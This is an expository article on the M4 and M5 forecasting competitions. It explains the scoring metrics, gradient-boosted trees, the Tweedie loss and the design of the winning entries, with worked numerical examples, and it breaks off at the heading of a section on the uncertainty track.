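*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to weight the forecasts of nine methods, each fitted to one series at a time. The methods included ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, two naive forecasts and a small neural network.

Montero-Manso (2018), in *Methodology*, explains the procedure. The team held back the end of each series, fitted the nine methods to the rest, and recorded each method's error. They also calculated 42 features of each series, such as its length and the strength of its trend and seasonality. They then trained gradient-boosted trees on all the series to turn these features into nine numbers, y_1 to y_9, and converted the numbers into weights:

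w_i = exp(y_i) / [exp(y_1) + … + exp(y_9)]

The weights are always positive and add up to 1, which Montero-Manso expected to reduce overfitting compared with unrestricted weights. Training minimised the weighted average of the nine methods' errors. If two methods had OWA errors of 0.8 and 1.0 on some series, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give an average of 0.85. For the final forecasts, the team refitted the nine methods to the full series and applied the weights the trees predicted.

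Estimated weights had often done no better than a simple average, but these trees learned from 100,000 series, which makes the weights much less noisy. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that the learned combination had an OWA 14% lower than a simple average of the same nine methods. But the simple average gives the naive forecasts as much weight as ARIMA, so the learned weights would have a smaller advantage over an average of carefully chosen methods.

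A much simpler entry did well through careful choice of methods, without learning anything across series. In *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models*, Petropoulos and Svetunkov (2020) took the median (the average of the middle two) of forecasts from four statistical methods: ARIMA, a version of Theta and two kinds of exponential smoothing. The entry came sixth with an OWA of 0.848, only 1.2% higher than the runner-up's. Used alone, the four methods had sMAPEs 2.6% to 8.5% higher than the median's.

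### Pure machine learning fails again

According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), eight of the 49 competitors used machine learning, six of them without any traditional method. The University of Nicosia reports that none of these six beat Comb and only one beat Naive 2. The organisers thought this supported the findings of their 2018 test.

Bojer and Meldgaard report another explanation from Fry and Brundage, two forecasters at Google, who suggested that machine learning did poorly because entrants had no explanatory variables and no information about how the series were related. The Kaggle results fit this explanation, since machine learning did best where such information was useful. The Wikipedia contest fits less well, because neural networks won it with hardly any explanatory variables.

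### A dispute over labels

People could draw opposite conclusions from the M4 results, depending on how they classified the two leading methods. The organisers called Smyl's entry a hybrid and the runner-up a combination, and concluded that neither statistical nor machine-learning methods had much value on their own. Bojer and Meldgaard cited the same two entries as evidence that complex machine-learning methods could beat simple ones.

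Januschowski and colleagues thought the distinction between statistical and machine-learning methods was "probably of a tribal nature", reflecting the habits of two research communities rather than a difference between the methods. They proposed classifying methods as local or global, along with eight other distinctions. One of these separated model-driven methods, which assume a particular structure and need little data, from data-driven methods, which make few assumptions but need a lot of data. The table sorts some of the M4 results by what each method learned from one series and what it learned from many.

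| Method | OWA | Learned from one series | Learned across series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 0.821 | Smoothing parameters and starting seasonal factors | Network weights |
| DeepAR, run after the competition | 0.837 | Nothing except a scale | Network weights |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues | 0.838 | The nine forecasting methods | Rules for weighting them |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov | 0.848 | All four forecasting methods | Nothing |
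| Comb | 0.898 | All three smoothing methods | Nothing |

DeepAR, an Amazon recurrent network, contains no exponential smoothing, so it counts as pure machine learning by the organisers' labels. It would have finished just ahead of the runner-up, and it even had a lower MASE than Smyl's hybrid, 1.50 against 1.54. Januschowski and colleagues ran it after the outcomes were public, but with its default settings, which left them less room to tune it to those outcomes. The result makes it hard to blame machine learning itself for the failure of the six pure entries.

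The two leading entries both learned part of their method across series and estimated the rest separately for each series, a similarity that the organisers' labels obscure. But the advantage was small. The purely local median of four methods had an OWA only 3.3% higher than the winner's, and it beat Comb, also purely local, by 5.6%. On the M4's data, choosing and combining local methods well therefore mattered at least as much as training across series.

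## How did the M5 competition test the claim?

The M5 organisers obtained Walmart sales data that included the dates, prices and product groups missing from the M4. According to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page, one aim was to compare machine learning with standard statistical methods and weigh any gain in accuracy against the extra complexity and cost. The organisers ran the contest on Kaggle, so thousands of people with machine-learning experience could test the claim that simple methods forecast as well as complex ones.

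The competition had two tracks, which used the same data and split $100,000 in prizes equally. In the accuracy track, entrants forecast a single figure for each of the next 28 days. In the uncertainty track, they forecast the median and four ranges that should contain the actual sales 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% of the time. The organisers scored these forecasts with pinball loss, which penalises forecasts that are too high at a different rate from those that are too low.

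### 42,840 series from ten stores

The data cover daily unit sales of 3,049 products from January 29, 2011 to June 19, 2016 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M5 Accuracy competition*, 2020). The products belong to three categories (foods, household goods and hobbies) and seven departments. Four of the ten stores are in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. Each product has a separate series for each store, for a total of 30,490 series. The organisers also added these series together in eleven ways.

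| Level | Each series contains the sales of | Series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 1 |
| 2 | One state | 3 |
| 3 | One store | 10 |
| 4 | One category | 3 |
| 5 | One department | 7 |
| 6 | One category in one state | 9 |
| 7 | One department in one state | 21 |
| 8 | One category in one store | 30 |
| 9 | One department in one store | 70 |
| 10 | One product in all stores | 3,049 |
| 11 | One product in one state | 9,147 |
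| 12 | One product in one store | 30,490 |
| | Total | 42,840 |

Entrants submitted forecasts only for level 12, and the organisers summed them to get forecasts for the other levels. This guaranteed that the forecasts for a state's stores added up to the forecast for the state. Entrants could work bottom-up, by forecasting each product in each store directly, or top-down, by forecasting total sales and dividing the result according to recent shares. For example, if the forecast total was 40,000 units and a product in one store had recently made up 0.01% of sales, its forecast was 4 units.

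### Days without sales

Most products in a given store don't sell every day. In *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021) sorted the 30,490 series by how often sales occur and how much the amount sold varies. They classed 73% as intermittent, with frequent gaps between sales but fairly steady amounts, and 17% as lumpy, with frequent gaps and variable amounts. Only 7% were smooth, and the remaining 3% sold regularly but in erratic amounts. The series averaged 1,507 days because many products went on sale after 2011.

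Walmart's prices helped entrants interpret the zeros in the sales data. The data give an average price for each product, store and week, and a missing price means the store did not sell the product that week. But the data don't include stock levels, so a zero in a week with a price could mean that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty.

The calendar listed sporting, cultural, national and religious events, such as the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter. It also marked the days when stores in each state accepted purchases made with benefits from SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme for low-income families. Many states spread these benefits over ten days of the month, and the organisers treated the SNAP days as a kind of promotion. Ordinary promotions mattered less at Walmart than at many retailers because, as Theodorou and colleagues note, Walmart keeps its prices constantly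 low.

### Why related series favour global models

In the M4, the series came from different fields, had different frequencies and did not line up in time. Makridakis and colleagues argue that this kept global models from performing as well as they could. The M5 series covered the same dates in the same ten stores.

The training data, for example, covers six Super Bowls. A local model for one snack in one store must estimate the game's effect on sales from at most six Sundays, and a few chance purchases can distort the sales figure for each. A global model is trained on those Sundays across thousands of series, so it can average out the chance purchases. It can also learn that the effect is larger for snacks than for soap.

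However, the global model has only six Super Bowls to learn from. If snow kept customers at home on one of them, it reduced sales of many products at once, so averaging over products doesn't remove the effect.

### A public leaderboard, then a blind forecast

The competition began on March 3, 2020. Entrants received the first 1,913 days of sales and forecast the next 28, which the organisers kept hidden. Until May 31, each team could submit up to five sets of forecasts a day, and Kaggle showed the scores on a public leaderboard.

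As in earlier Kaggle contests, teams could overfit to this feedback. Suppose a team submitted five sets of forecasts a day for 90 days, or 450 in total. If all were equally good and their scores differed only by independent luck, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would score about 0.03 better than the average, and the team could easily mistake this for progress.

On June 1, the organisers released the data for the 28 hidden days and asked for forecasts of the next 28 days, May 23 to June 19, 2016. Teams could update their models with the new data and keep submitting until the end of June, but they no longer saw any scores. The 0.03 lead in the example above would disappear, because luck in the first period does not carry over to the second.

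Each team could enter only one set of forecasts in the final ranking. If a team did not choose one, Kaggle used the set that had scored best in the first phase, the one most likely to have benefited from luck. In the accuracy track, 5,507 teams made 88,136 submissions, 78% of them during the first phase. More than half of the teams (2,939) submitted nothing after that phase, so their forecasts did not use the latest four weeks of sales.

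The organisers chose the test period at random from about six years of Walmart data, but required that it leave more than five years for training and that the validation and test data include at least two special events. The leaderboard period included Orthodox Easter and Mother's Day, while the final period included Memorial Day and the NBA finals. Tuning a model closely to Mother's Day would therefore not have helped a team in the final ranking.

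The blind forecast prevented teams from tuning their models to the test data. But a team could still be lucky in a single 28-day period, as Ma and Fildes (2021) objected in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*.

Researchers could also check the M5's results more easily than those of earlier Kaggle contests. Prizewinners had to supply code and documentation, and the organisers reran their methods to confirm that they produced nearly the same scores. The organisers' public repository, Mcompetitions' *M5-methods*, includes the test data, the scoring code and the forecasts of the top 50 teams in each track.

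### Twenty-four benchmarks and ten predictions

The organisers ran 24 benchmark methods in the accuracy track, of which 16 were statistical, four used machine learning and four were combinations.

| Type | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive; seasonal naive with a weekly cycle | 2 |
| Simple averages | Simple exponential smoothing; moving average | 2 |
| Methods for intermittent sales | Croston's method and five alternatives | 6 |
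| Automatically selected exponential smoothing | Bottom-up; top-down; top-down with explanatory variables | 3 |
| Automatically selected ARIMA | Bottom-up; top-down; top-down with explanatory variables | 3 |
| Local machine learning | Multilayer perceptron; random forest | 2 |
| Global machine learning | Multilayer perceptron; random forest | 2 |
| Combinations | Averages of two of the above methods or forecasts | 4 |

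Croston's method, a standard choice for intermittent sales since 1972, separately smooths the size of each sale and the interval between sales, then divides the smoothed size by the smoothed interval. If a shop sells three units every sixth day, the forecast is 3/6, or half a unit a day. The other methods for intermittent sales correct a bias in this ratio, lower the forecast when a product stops selling, or first combine daily sales into totals for longer periods, fewer of which are zero.

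The organisers used ES_bu as the main standard of comparison because it was the most accurate single benchmark and is easy to run with ordinary forecasting software. ES_bu forecasts sales of each product in each store with an automatically selected exponential smoothing model, which can include a weekly pattern, then sums these forecasts to get the higher levels.

The two perceptrons allowed a direct comparison of local and global training. The local version took the last 14 days as inputs and had 28 units in its middle layer, which makes 28 × 15 + 29 = 449 weights. The organisers trained ten such networks for every series and used their median forecast. For the global version, they trained on three randomly chosen 14-day windows from each series, or 91,470 windows in all. They also gave it two figures describing how irregular each product's sales were. (Ma and Fildes describe all the benchmarks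 as local, but the global perceptron and the global random forest are exceptions.)

Only two benchmarks used explanatory variables, one based on exponential smoothing and the other on ARIMA. Both used the number of the three states that accepted SNAP purchases on a given day and whether there was a special event. Neither used prices, and none of the machine-learning benchmarks used prices or the calendar. If an entrant beat ES_bu using a global model, prices and holidays, one could not tell from the comparison alone which of the three had helped.

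Five days before the M5 competition launched, the organisers also submitted ten predictions about its findings, which they later evaluated in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022). Recording the predictions in advance made it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. By the organisers' own assessment, most of their predictions about accuracy came true.

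### Scoring series full of zeros

The M4 had used sMAPE and MASE, but both work poorly for intermittent sales. sMAPE breaks down on days without sales. MASE avoids this problem but uses absolute errors, which favor forecasts of the median, and the median is zero for any product that sells on fewer than half of all days.

If a product sells one unit on three days out of ten and nothing on the other seven, its mean sales are 0.3 units a day.

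| Forecast for every day | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

For a product that sells nothing on most days, absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median, which is zero. A shop that relied on this forecast would stop ordering the product. Squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean. Means also add up across products, which medians generally don't. If 1,000 products each sell an average of 0.3 units a day, the shop sells about 300 units a day, but the sum of their medians is zero.

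The organisers therefore adapted MASE to squared errors. For each series they calculated the root mean squared scaled error:

RMSSE = √{ [(1 / h) × Σ (Y_t − F_t)²] / [(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (Y_t − Y_{t−1})²] }

The symbols are the same as in MASE, and the horizon h is 28 days. The numerator is the mean squared error of the forecasts. The denominator is the mean squared error of the one-day-ahead naive forecast on the training data, calculated from the product's first sale onward because the zeros before that would make the naive forecast seem more accurate than it was.

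The overall score is a weighted sum, the WRMSSE:

WRMSSE = Σ w_i × RMSSE_i

Lower scores are better. The weight w_i depends on the series' dollar sales in the last 28 days of the training data, so errors on products that bring in more money count for more.

### A worked example

Take two products and a horizon of two days.

| | Past sales | Actual sales | Forecasts | Dollar sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
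| Product A | 2, 4, 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | $300 |
| Product B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | $100 |

Product A's past sales changed by 2, −1 and 2. The mean of the squared changes is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3, which is the denominator. Both forecasts for A miss by one unit, so their mean squared error is 1, and the RMSSE is √(1/3) = 0.577. Product B's sales changed by one unit each day, so its denominator is 1. Its forecasts also miss by one unit, so its RMSSE is 1.

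Product A accounts for three quarters of the dollar sales, so the weighted score is 0.75 × 0.577 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.683.

The M5 also scored the totals. In this example, total sales were 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the past, then 4 and 8 in the forecast period, while the forecasts add up to 6 and 6. The mean squared past change is 2/3 and the mean squared error is 4, so the RMSSE is √(4 ÷ 2/3) = √6 ≈ 2.449. If the two levels count equally, the overall score is (0.683 + 2.449)/2 = 1.566.

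The score for the total is so poor because both forecasts were too high on the first day and too low on the second. If product B had sold two units on the first day and none on the second, its RMSSE would still be 1, but the errors would cancel in the total and the overall score would fall to 0.342. An entrant could therefore do well on individual products and still get a poor overall score by making the same mistake on all of them.

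### Twelve levels with equal weight

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, write the weights as:

w_i = (1 / 12) × (dollar sales of series i) / (total dollar sales)

Every level contains the same sales, divided up differently, so the weights within each level add up to 1/12. The single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. Levels 1 to 9 contain 154 series but determine three quarters of the score. Earlier Kaggle contests for grocery retailers had scored only forecasts of each product's sales in each store, according to Ma and Fildes.

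Makridakis and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that a useful method should forecast well at every level, and that the M5 did not concern a business decision that would favour one level. But a manager who restocks shelves needs forecasts at level 12, which determines only a twelfth of the score. Hewamalage and colleagues also found that this scoring system made the ranking of the leading methods less reliable.

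## Which methods won the M5 accuracy track, and by how much?

YeonJun In, a final-year undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, won the accuracy track, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page. The winning WRMSSE was 0.520, 22.4% lower than that of ES_bu, the best benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues point out that the winners of the M3 and M4 had beaten the corresponding benchmarks by less than 10%.

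| Entry or benchmark | WRMSSE | Compared with ES_bu |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, YeonJun In | 0.520 | 22.4% better |
| 2nd, Matthias Anderer | 0.528 | 21.3% better |
| 3rd, Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 0.536 | 20.2% better |
| 4th, Masanori Miyahara | 0.536 | 20.1% better |
| 5th, Alan Lahoud | 0.536 | 20.1% better |
| 50th | 0.576 | 14.2% better |
| ES_bu | 0.671 | – |
| Seasonal naive | 0.847 | 26% worse |
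| Croston's method | 0.957 | 43% worse |
| Global perceptron | 0.961 | 43% worse |
| Naive | 1.752 | 161% worse |

Only the top five teams improved on ES_bu by more than 20%. Another 101 improved on it by more than 10%. Of the 5,507 teams, only 415, or 7.5%, beat it, and more than half did worse than the naive forecast.

Many of these teams had stopped early, since 2,939 submitted nothing in the second phase. But even if all 415 teams that beat ES_bu were among the other 2,568, they made up only 16% of that group.

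Some teams also failed to choose their best submission for the final ranking. If every team had chosen its best, 672 would have beaten ES_bu. Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores caused these choices. The count of 672 somewhat overstates the teams' skill, though, because the best of a team's many submissions scores well partly by luck.

### Large gains on totals, small gains on products

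| Level | Series | ES_bu | Winner | Winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| 2 | State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| 3 | Store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| 4 | Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% |
| 5 | Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| 6 | State and category | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% |
| 7 | State and department | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% |
| 8 | Store and category | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% |
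| 9 | Store and department | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| 10 | Product | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| 11 | Product and state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% |
| 12 | Product and store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

The top 50 teams show the same pattern, beating ES_bu on average by about 40% on total sales, 23% at levels 5 to 7, and 3% at the three product levels, where some did worse than ES_bu. Because all levels count equally, about 94% of the winner's lead over ES_bu came from levels 1 to 9.

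When the sales of thousands of products are added together, much of the chance variation cancels, which leaves a weekly pattern and a trend that a good method can predict. One product's daily sales in one store are mostly chance, which no method can forecast, so a 3% gain at level 12 may be a larger share of the avoidable error than it seems. Nobody knows what a forecaster who knew every product's true average sales would score, but if that score were 0.86, the winner would have removed more than half of the error that ES_bu could have avoided.

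The top 50 teams' errors grew over the 28-day horizon at the product levels but stayed about the same at most of the higher levels. At many levels, the errors were larger at weekends, so even the leading methods had missed part of the weekly pattern.

No team was best at every aggregation level. Among the top 50 teams, the winner had the lowest error at levels 3, 7, 8 and 9 but ranked only 11th to 13th at the product levels.

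### How gradient boosting works

Four of the five prizewinning entries used LightGBM. A small example shows how its boosted trees correct the errors of earlier ones.

Suppose we have a product's sales on four days and want to predict them from whether each day fell on a weekend and whether the price was reduced. Boosting starts by forecasting the mean, 6 units, for every day. The errors are −4, −2, 0 and 6, and their squares add up to 56. The software then fits a small tree to these errors instead of to the sales.

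A tree with one split can divide the days by weekend or by price. Dividing them by weekend would reduce the sum of squared errors to 20, and dividing them by price only to 40, so the software splits by weekend. The errors average −3 on weekdays and 3 at weekends. The software multiplies these averages by a learning rate, here 0.5, before adding them to the forecasts, which change by −1.5 on weekdays and 1.5 at weekends.

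It then calculates the new errors and fits a second tree to them. This time, splitting the days by price works better. The errors average −2 at the normal price and 2 at the reduced price, so it lowers the normal-price forecasts by 1 and raises the reduced-price forecasts by 1.

| Day | Sales | First forecast | After one tree | After two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, normal price | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
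| Weekday, reduced price | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Weekend, normal price | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Weekend, reduced price | 12 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Mean squared error | | 14 | 7.25 | 4.25 |

M5 entrants repeated this step hundreds or thousands of times, with larger trees and millions of rows of data.

Boosting can overfit because adding trees keeps lowering the training error even when only noise is left to fit. With larger trees, the model in the example could eventually match all four days exactly. A low learning rate limits the damage any one tree can do if its split fits noise.

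Each tree fits the forecast errors when the loss function is squared error. For other loss functions, it fits the negative gradient, which measures how a small change in each forecast would reduce the loss. *Dispersion Modeling in Zero-inflated Tweedie Models with Applications to Insurance Claim Data* (2024) describes this general procedure. Forecasters can therefore keep the same software and change only the loss function.

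### The Tweedie loss

Three of the five prizewinning entries used a loss function based on the Tweedie distribution, which suits data with many zeros and a few large values. *Tweedie Gradient Boosting for Extremely Unbalanced Zero-inflated Data* (2018) describes the distribution as the sum of a random number of random amounts. In a shop, these could be the number of times customers buy a product in a day and the quantity they buy each time. The number of purchases follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so the probability of a day without sales is exp(−λ). If customers buy the product once every two days on average, λ is 0.5 and that probability is 61%.

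The distribution isn't an exact description of unit sales, since it allows a customer to buy 1.37 packets of coffee. It is useful because of how it weighs errors. The model forecasts the logarithm of the mean, which keeps the forecast μ above zero, and each tree fits the quantity

(Y − μ) / μ^(ρ − 1)

Y is the actual value, and ρ is a number between 1 and 2 that the forecaster chooses. For a group of days that share one forecast, this quantity averages to zero when μ equals their mean sales. The Tweedie loss, like squared error, therefore leads to forecasts of the mean.

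Unlike squared error, the Tweedie loss assumes that sales vary more for products that sell more, with variance proportional to μ^ρ, where μ is mean sales. With ρ = 1.5 and a proportionality constant of 1, a product that sells 0.25 units a day has a standard deviation of about 0.35, and one that sells 100 a day has a standard deviation of about 32. Squared error penalises a three-unit error equally for both products, though it is very large for the first and trivial for the second. When one model learns from both, the Tweedie loss stops the fast seller's ordinary fluctuations from dominating the training. The WRMSSE also scales each product's errors by the size of its past fluctuations, so training and scoring weight errors in roughly the same way.

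### Recursive and direct forecasts

Past sales are useful inputs, but a forecaster who predicts 28 days at once doesn't yet know most of the sales leading up to the later days. A recursive model (termed "iterative" in the 2018 test) uses its own forecasts in place of the missing sales. If one input is average sales over the previous seven days, the average for the first day of the forecast uses only actual sales. The average for the fifth day uses three days of actual sales and four of forecasts, and from the eighth day onward it uses only forecasts.

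Errors can build up this way. If a model relied only on the previous day's figure and was 2% too high at every step, its forecast for the 28th day would be 74% too high.

A direct model uses only actual sales. If one direct model has to cover all 28 days, it can only use sales from at least 28 days before the day being forecast, so its forecast for tomorrow leaves out the latest 27 days. Separate models for shorter parts of the horizon reduce this problem, because a model for the first week alone can use sales from seven days before the day being forecast. However, the forecaster then has to train more models.

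### The winner's 220 models

YeonJun In's entry combined recursive and direct LightGBM models. It grouped the product-store series by store (10 groups), by store and category (30), and by store and department (70), then trained one model of each type for every group, 220 in all. Each series belonged to three groups and so had six forecasts, and the final forecast was their simple average. The inputs included past sales, prices, promotions, special events, the calendar and the identity of the product.

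*Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling using machine learning* (In and Jung, 2022) calls this grouping partial pooling. Each model still had plenty of data, since a store's 3,049 products, with an average history of 1,507 days, provide about 4.6 million rows.

*Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* (Wellens, Udenio and Boute, 2021) traces much of the winning design to a notebook that a Kaggle user shared publicly during the competition, which used one recursive LightGBM model per store. The winner adapted this notebook with minor changes, then built the other versions from it. Together the 220 models contained 660,000 trees, an average of 3,000 each, compared with 500 in the organisers' global random forest.

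The winner did not use early stopping. According to Wellens and colleagues, most of the models' settings were never tuned, and 210 of the 220 models had identical settings. This was the main protection against overfitting, because each setting that a forecaster tunes on held-back data is another chance to fit the noise in those data.

The winner tested the models on the last four 28-day periods of the known data and compared both the mean and the standard deviation of their errors. A model with errors of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.77 has the same mean error as one with 0.53 every time, but it would sometimes give a shop much worse forecasts. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable than the direct ones, so the winner combined them.

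Averaging reduces variance only if the models make different errors. If six forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two is 0.8, the typical error of their average is about 9% smaller than that of a single forecast. Training the six models on different groups and with two forecasting approaches should have kept their errors from being too similar.

More averaging could have improved the winning entry. After the competition, Makridakis and colleagues averaged it with four other entries that had done best at particular levels, and the combination scored 0.510, 2% better than the winner. However, they chose these entries after seeing the results, so a forecaster could not have counted on that gain.

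Wellens and colleagues also tested how much the recursive store models depended on data from their own store. They replaced the ten store models with three state models, each trained on a sample no larger than one store's data. Accuracy fell by about 5% when they applied each model unchanged to every store in its state. They then kept the trees' splits but recalculated the values at the ends of the branches from one year of each store's sales. This restored the accuracy and still took about 25% less training time than the original ten models. The rules for when sales rise and fall therefore seem to be much the same across stores in a state, though the amounts differ.

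### The next four entries

| Place | Models | Forecasts averaged per series | Loss function | Data held back for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 LightGBM models | 6 | Tweedie | Last four 28-day periods |
| 2 | 50 LightGBM models, adjusted with a neural network | 5 | Asymmetric squared error | Last four 28-day periods |
| 3 | 43 recurrent neural networks | 43 | Modified Tweedie | Last fourteen 28-day periods |
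| 4 | 40 LightGBM models | 1 | Tweedie | Last five 28-day periods |
| 5 | 7 LightGBM models | 1 | Poisson | 500 random days |

Matthias Anderer came second by forecasting total sales separately and making the product forecasts agree with that total. In *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, Anderer and Li (2021) explain that one LightGBM model per store forecast each product from prices, the calendar and special events, without using past sales. They found that the forecasts were more stable without past sales, and argue that the other inputs matter more than recent sales for products that sell irregularly.

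Like other tree models, these could not extrapolate a trend. *Improving time series forecasting via nonlinear trend-adjusted tree-based models* (Kim and Seong, 2026) proposes removing the trend before fitting the trees.

Anderer instead used N-BEATS, a deep neural network that forecasts a series from its own past values. Anderer trained it on the 24 series at the top five levels, but only its forecast of total sales affected the result. In tests on the leaderboard period, the network began to overfit after about 12 rounds of training, so Anderer stopped at 10.

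To align the two sets of forecasts, Anderer changed the loss function of the LightGBM models. A multiplier λ scaled the gradient whenever a forecast was too low. Suppose a product sells nothing on half of all days and two units on the other half. With λ = 1, the best constant forecast is the mean, one unit. With any other λ, the best forecast F balances the two kinds of error:

λ × (2 − F) = F, so F = 2λ / (1 + λ)

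At λ = 0.95, F is 0.974, or 2.6% below the mean. A small change in λ therefore moves all the product forecasts slightly, and their sum moves with them. Anderer searched for the value that brought this sum closest to the N-BEATS forecast, settled on 0.95, and averaged five sets of models with values from 0.90 to 0.99. (The organisers describe the multipliers as a correction to finished forecasts, but in Anderer and Li's account they are part of the training.)

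Anderer also used several of LightGBM's standard protections against overfitting. Each tree used a random 85% of the rows and a random 85% of the inputs, and two penalties discouraged extreme values at the ends of branches.

The alignment worked as intended. Anderer's entry had the lowest error of the top 50 at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, but was among the three worst at all the product levels. At level 10 it scored 1.023, slightly worse than ES_bu's 1.012. Anderer and Li acknowledge that the method gives up some accuracy on products to gain more on totals, which was worthwhile because the M5 weighted all levels equally. The method's performance also depends on λ, whose best value differed between the leaderboard and final periods.

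Jeon and Seong's third-placed entry, described in *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting* (2022), was the only one of the five that didn't use LightGBM. It was based on DeepAR, Amazon's recurrent network. DeepAR normally receives the actual sales of the previous days during training, but when forecasting it has to use its own predictions, which may look quite different, especially for irregular sales. Jeon and Seong therefore trained the network on values sampled from its own predicted distribution, to make training more like real forecasting.

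Their 43 networks came from only 12 training runs. They saved each run at several late stages and used held-back data to choose which versions to keep. This resembles early stopping, except that averaging several stages makes the result depend less on the exact stopping point. Twenty-four of the networks also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The entry had the lowest error of the top 50 at levels 10 and 11 and tied for the lowest at level 12.

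Masanori Miyahara, who finished fourth, trained a direct LightGBM model for each store and each week of the forecast horizon. Miyahara did no averaging and did not tune the training settings, yet scored only about 3% worse than the winner. A large improvement over ES_bu therefore did not require an elaborate combination of models.

Alan Lahoud's entry was simpler still, with one recursive model per department and a final correction. If the forecasts for a department in one store averaged 90 units a day but sales had averaged 100 over the previous 28 days, the correction multiplied every product forecast in that group by 100/90. This removed any drift that the recursive forecasts had built up, but assumed that average sales would stay the same. For early stopping, Lahoud tested on 500 random days instead of the latest months. The training data would then have included days just before and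 after many of the test days, so this was a weaker check on overfitting.

### Why did trees do better than neural networks?

In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) say they were surprised by the success of trees because they had considered deep learning the best approach for this kind of data. They attribute it mainly to LightGBM working well as a black box, which entrants could use without changing its code. None of the top teams reported modifying the core algorithm. They could spend their time choosing inputs, testing, and combining models, whereas the M4's winning hybrid had required highly customised code.

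Part of this advantage came from the software. LightGBM handles missing values and categories such as product names with little preparation. It also already included the Tweedie loss, while none of the available neural-network forecasting packages did, so Jeon and Seong had to add it themselves.

Trees don't depend on the units of their inputs. A split at a price of $2 is the same as a split at 200 cents, so multiplying an input by a constant doesn't change the forecasts. Neural networks are often very sensitive to scale, which is especially a problem when past sales range from zero to hundreds of items.

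LightGBM's default settings are also good. One team finished 59th with LightGBM and very little work on the inputs. Januschowski and colleagues got poor results when they ran DeepAR on the M5 data with its default settings. The average error over nine quantiles of product-store sales was 0.440, and it fell to 0.347 when they replaced the default probability distribution with one designed for counts. An experienced user might make that change immediately, but a newcomer could have concluded that the method didn't work. Advice about one neural network also tends not to apply to another, while Kaggle users could reuse what they had learned about boosted trees in earlier contests.

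These are mostly reasons why trees were easier to use, and they don't establish that trees forecast sales better. LightGBM may also have filled the top ranks partly because it was popular. If nine out of ten serious entrants used it, we would expect it in about 45 of the top 50 entries even if neural networks were equally accurate. Nobody knows how many of the 5,507 teams used each method, so the number of LightGBM entries near the top is weak evidence of its accuracy.

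More direct evidence comes from Anderer, who tried DeepAR on the product series and found it difficult to improve on LightGBM. But that was one person's trial under time pressure, and Jeon and Seong came third with a modified DeepAR. Januschowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, say that Amazon used random forests for its hardest retail forecasts until deep-learning models replaced them after intense research. On their account, trees have the advantage in a four-month contest, though neural networks can win when a company has years to adapt them.

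Januschowski and colleagues also disagree with the organisers about expertise. The organisers, Makridakis and colleagues, note that the winner had little forecasting experience, and think that knowledge and experience may become less important as machine learning spreads. Januschowski and colleagues expect the largest future improvements to come from changes to the models themselves, and say those changes require experts.

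### A first for pure machine learning

Makridakis and colleagues concluded that the M5 was the first M competition in which all the top methods were "pure" machine learning and significantly outperformed every statistical benchmark and combination of benchmarks. In the M4, both leading methods relied on statistical models fitted to each series. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) calls the M5 result a milestone in machine learning's domination.

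The conclusion holds for the five prizewinners' overall scores, although the runner-up does worse than ES_bu if each series counts equally. The organisers' broader claim that all of the top 50 methods were machine learning is less certain. They obtained descriptions of only 17. Of these, the 16th-placed entry used a Kalman filter, a statistical method, for some series, and the 17th-placed entry averaged LightGBM with a pooled regression. *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) nevertheless repeats the claim about all 50.

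The result also revived the argument over what counts as a simple method. The organisers counted it as a win for "simple" machine-learning methods, while Alroomi and colleagues took it as evidence that complex methods can be more accurate than simple ones, though they stressed that it was the first such result. The model is complex in its number of parts, with 660,000 trees, but an undergraduate could assemble it from free software and a public notebook, which was hardly true of the complex methods that forecasters had distrusted since the 1970s.

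## Did machine learning also win the M5 uncertainty track?

Gradient-boosted trees also won the uncertainty track, with an error about 25% below the best benchmark's. A statistical model came sixth overall but gave the best forecasts of any entry for individual products in individual stores.

### Why average sales don't tell a shop how much to stock

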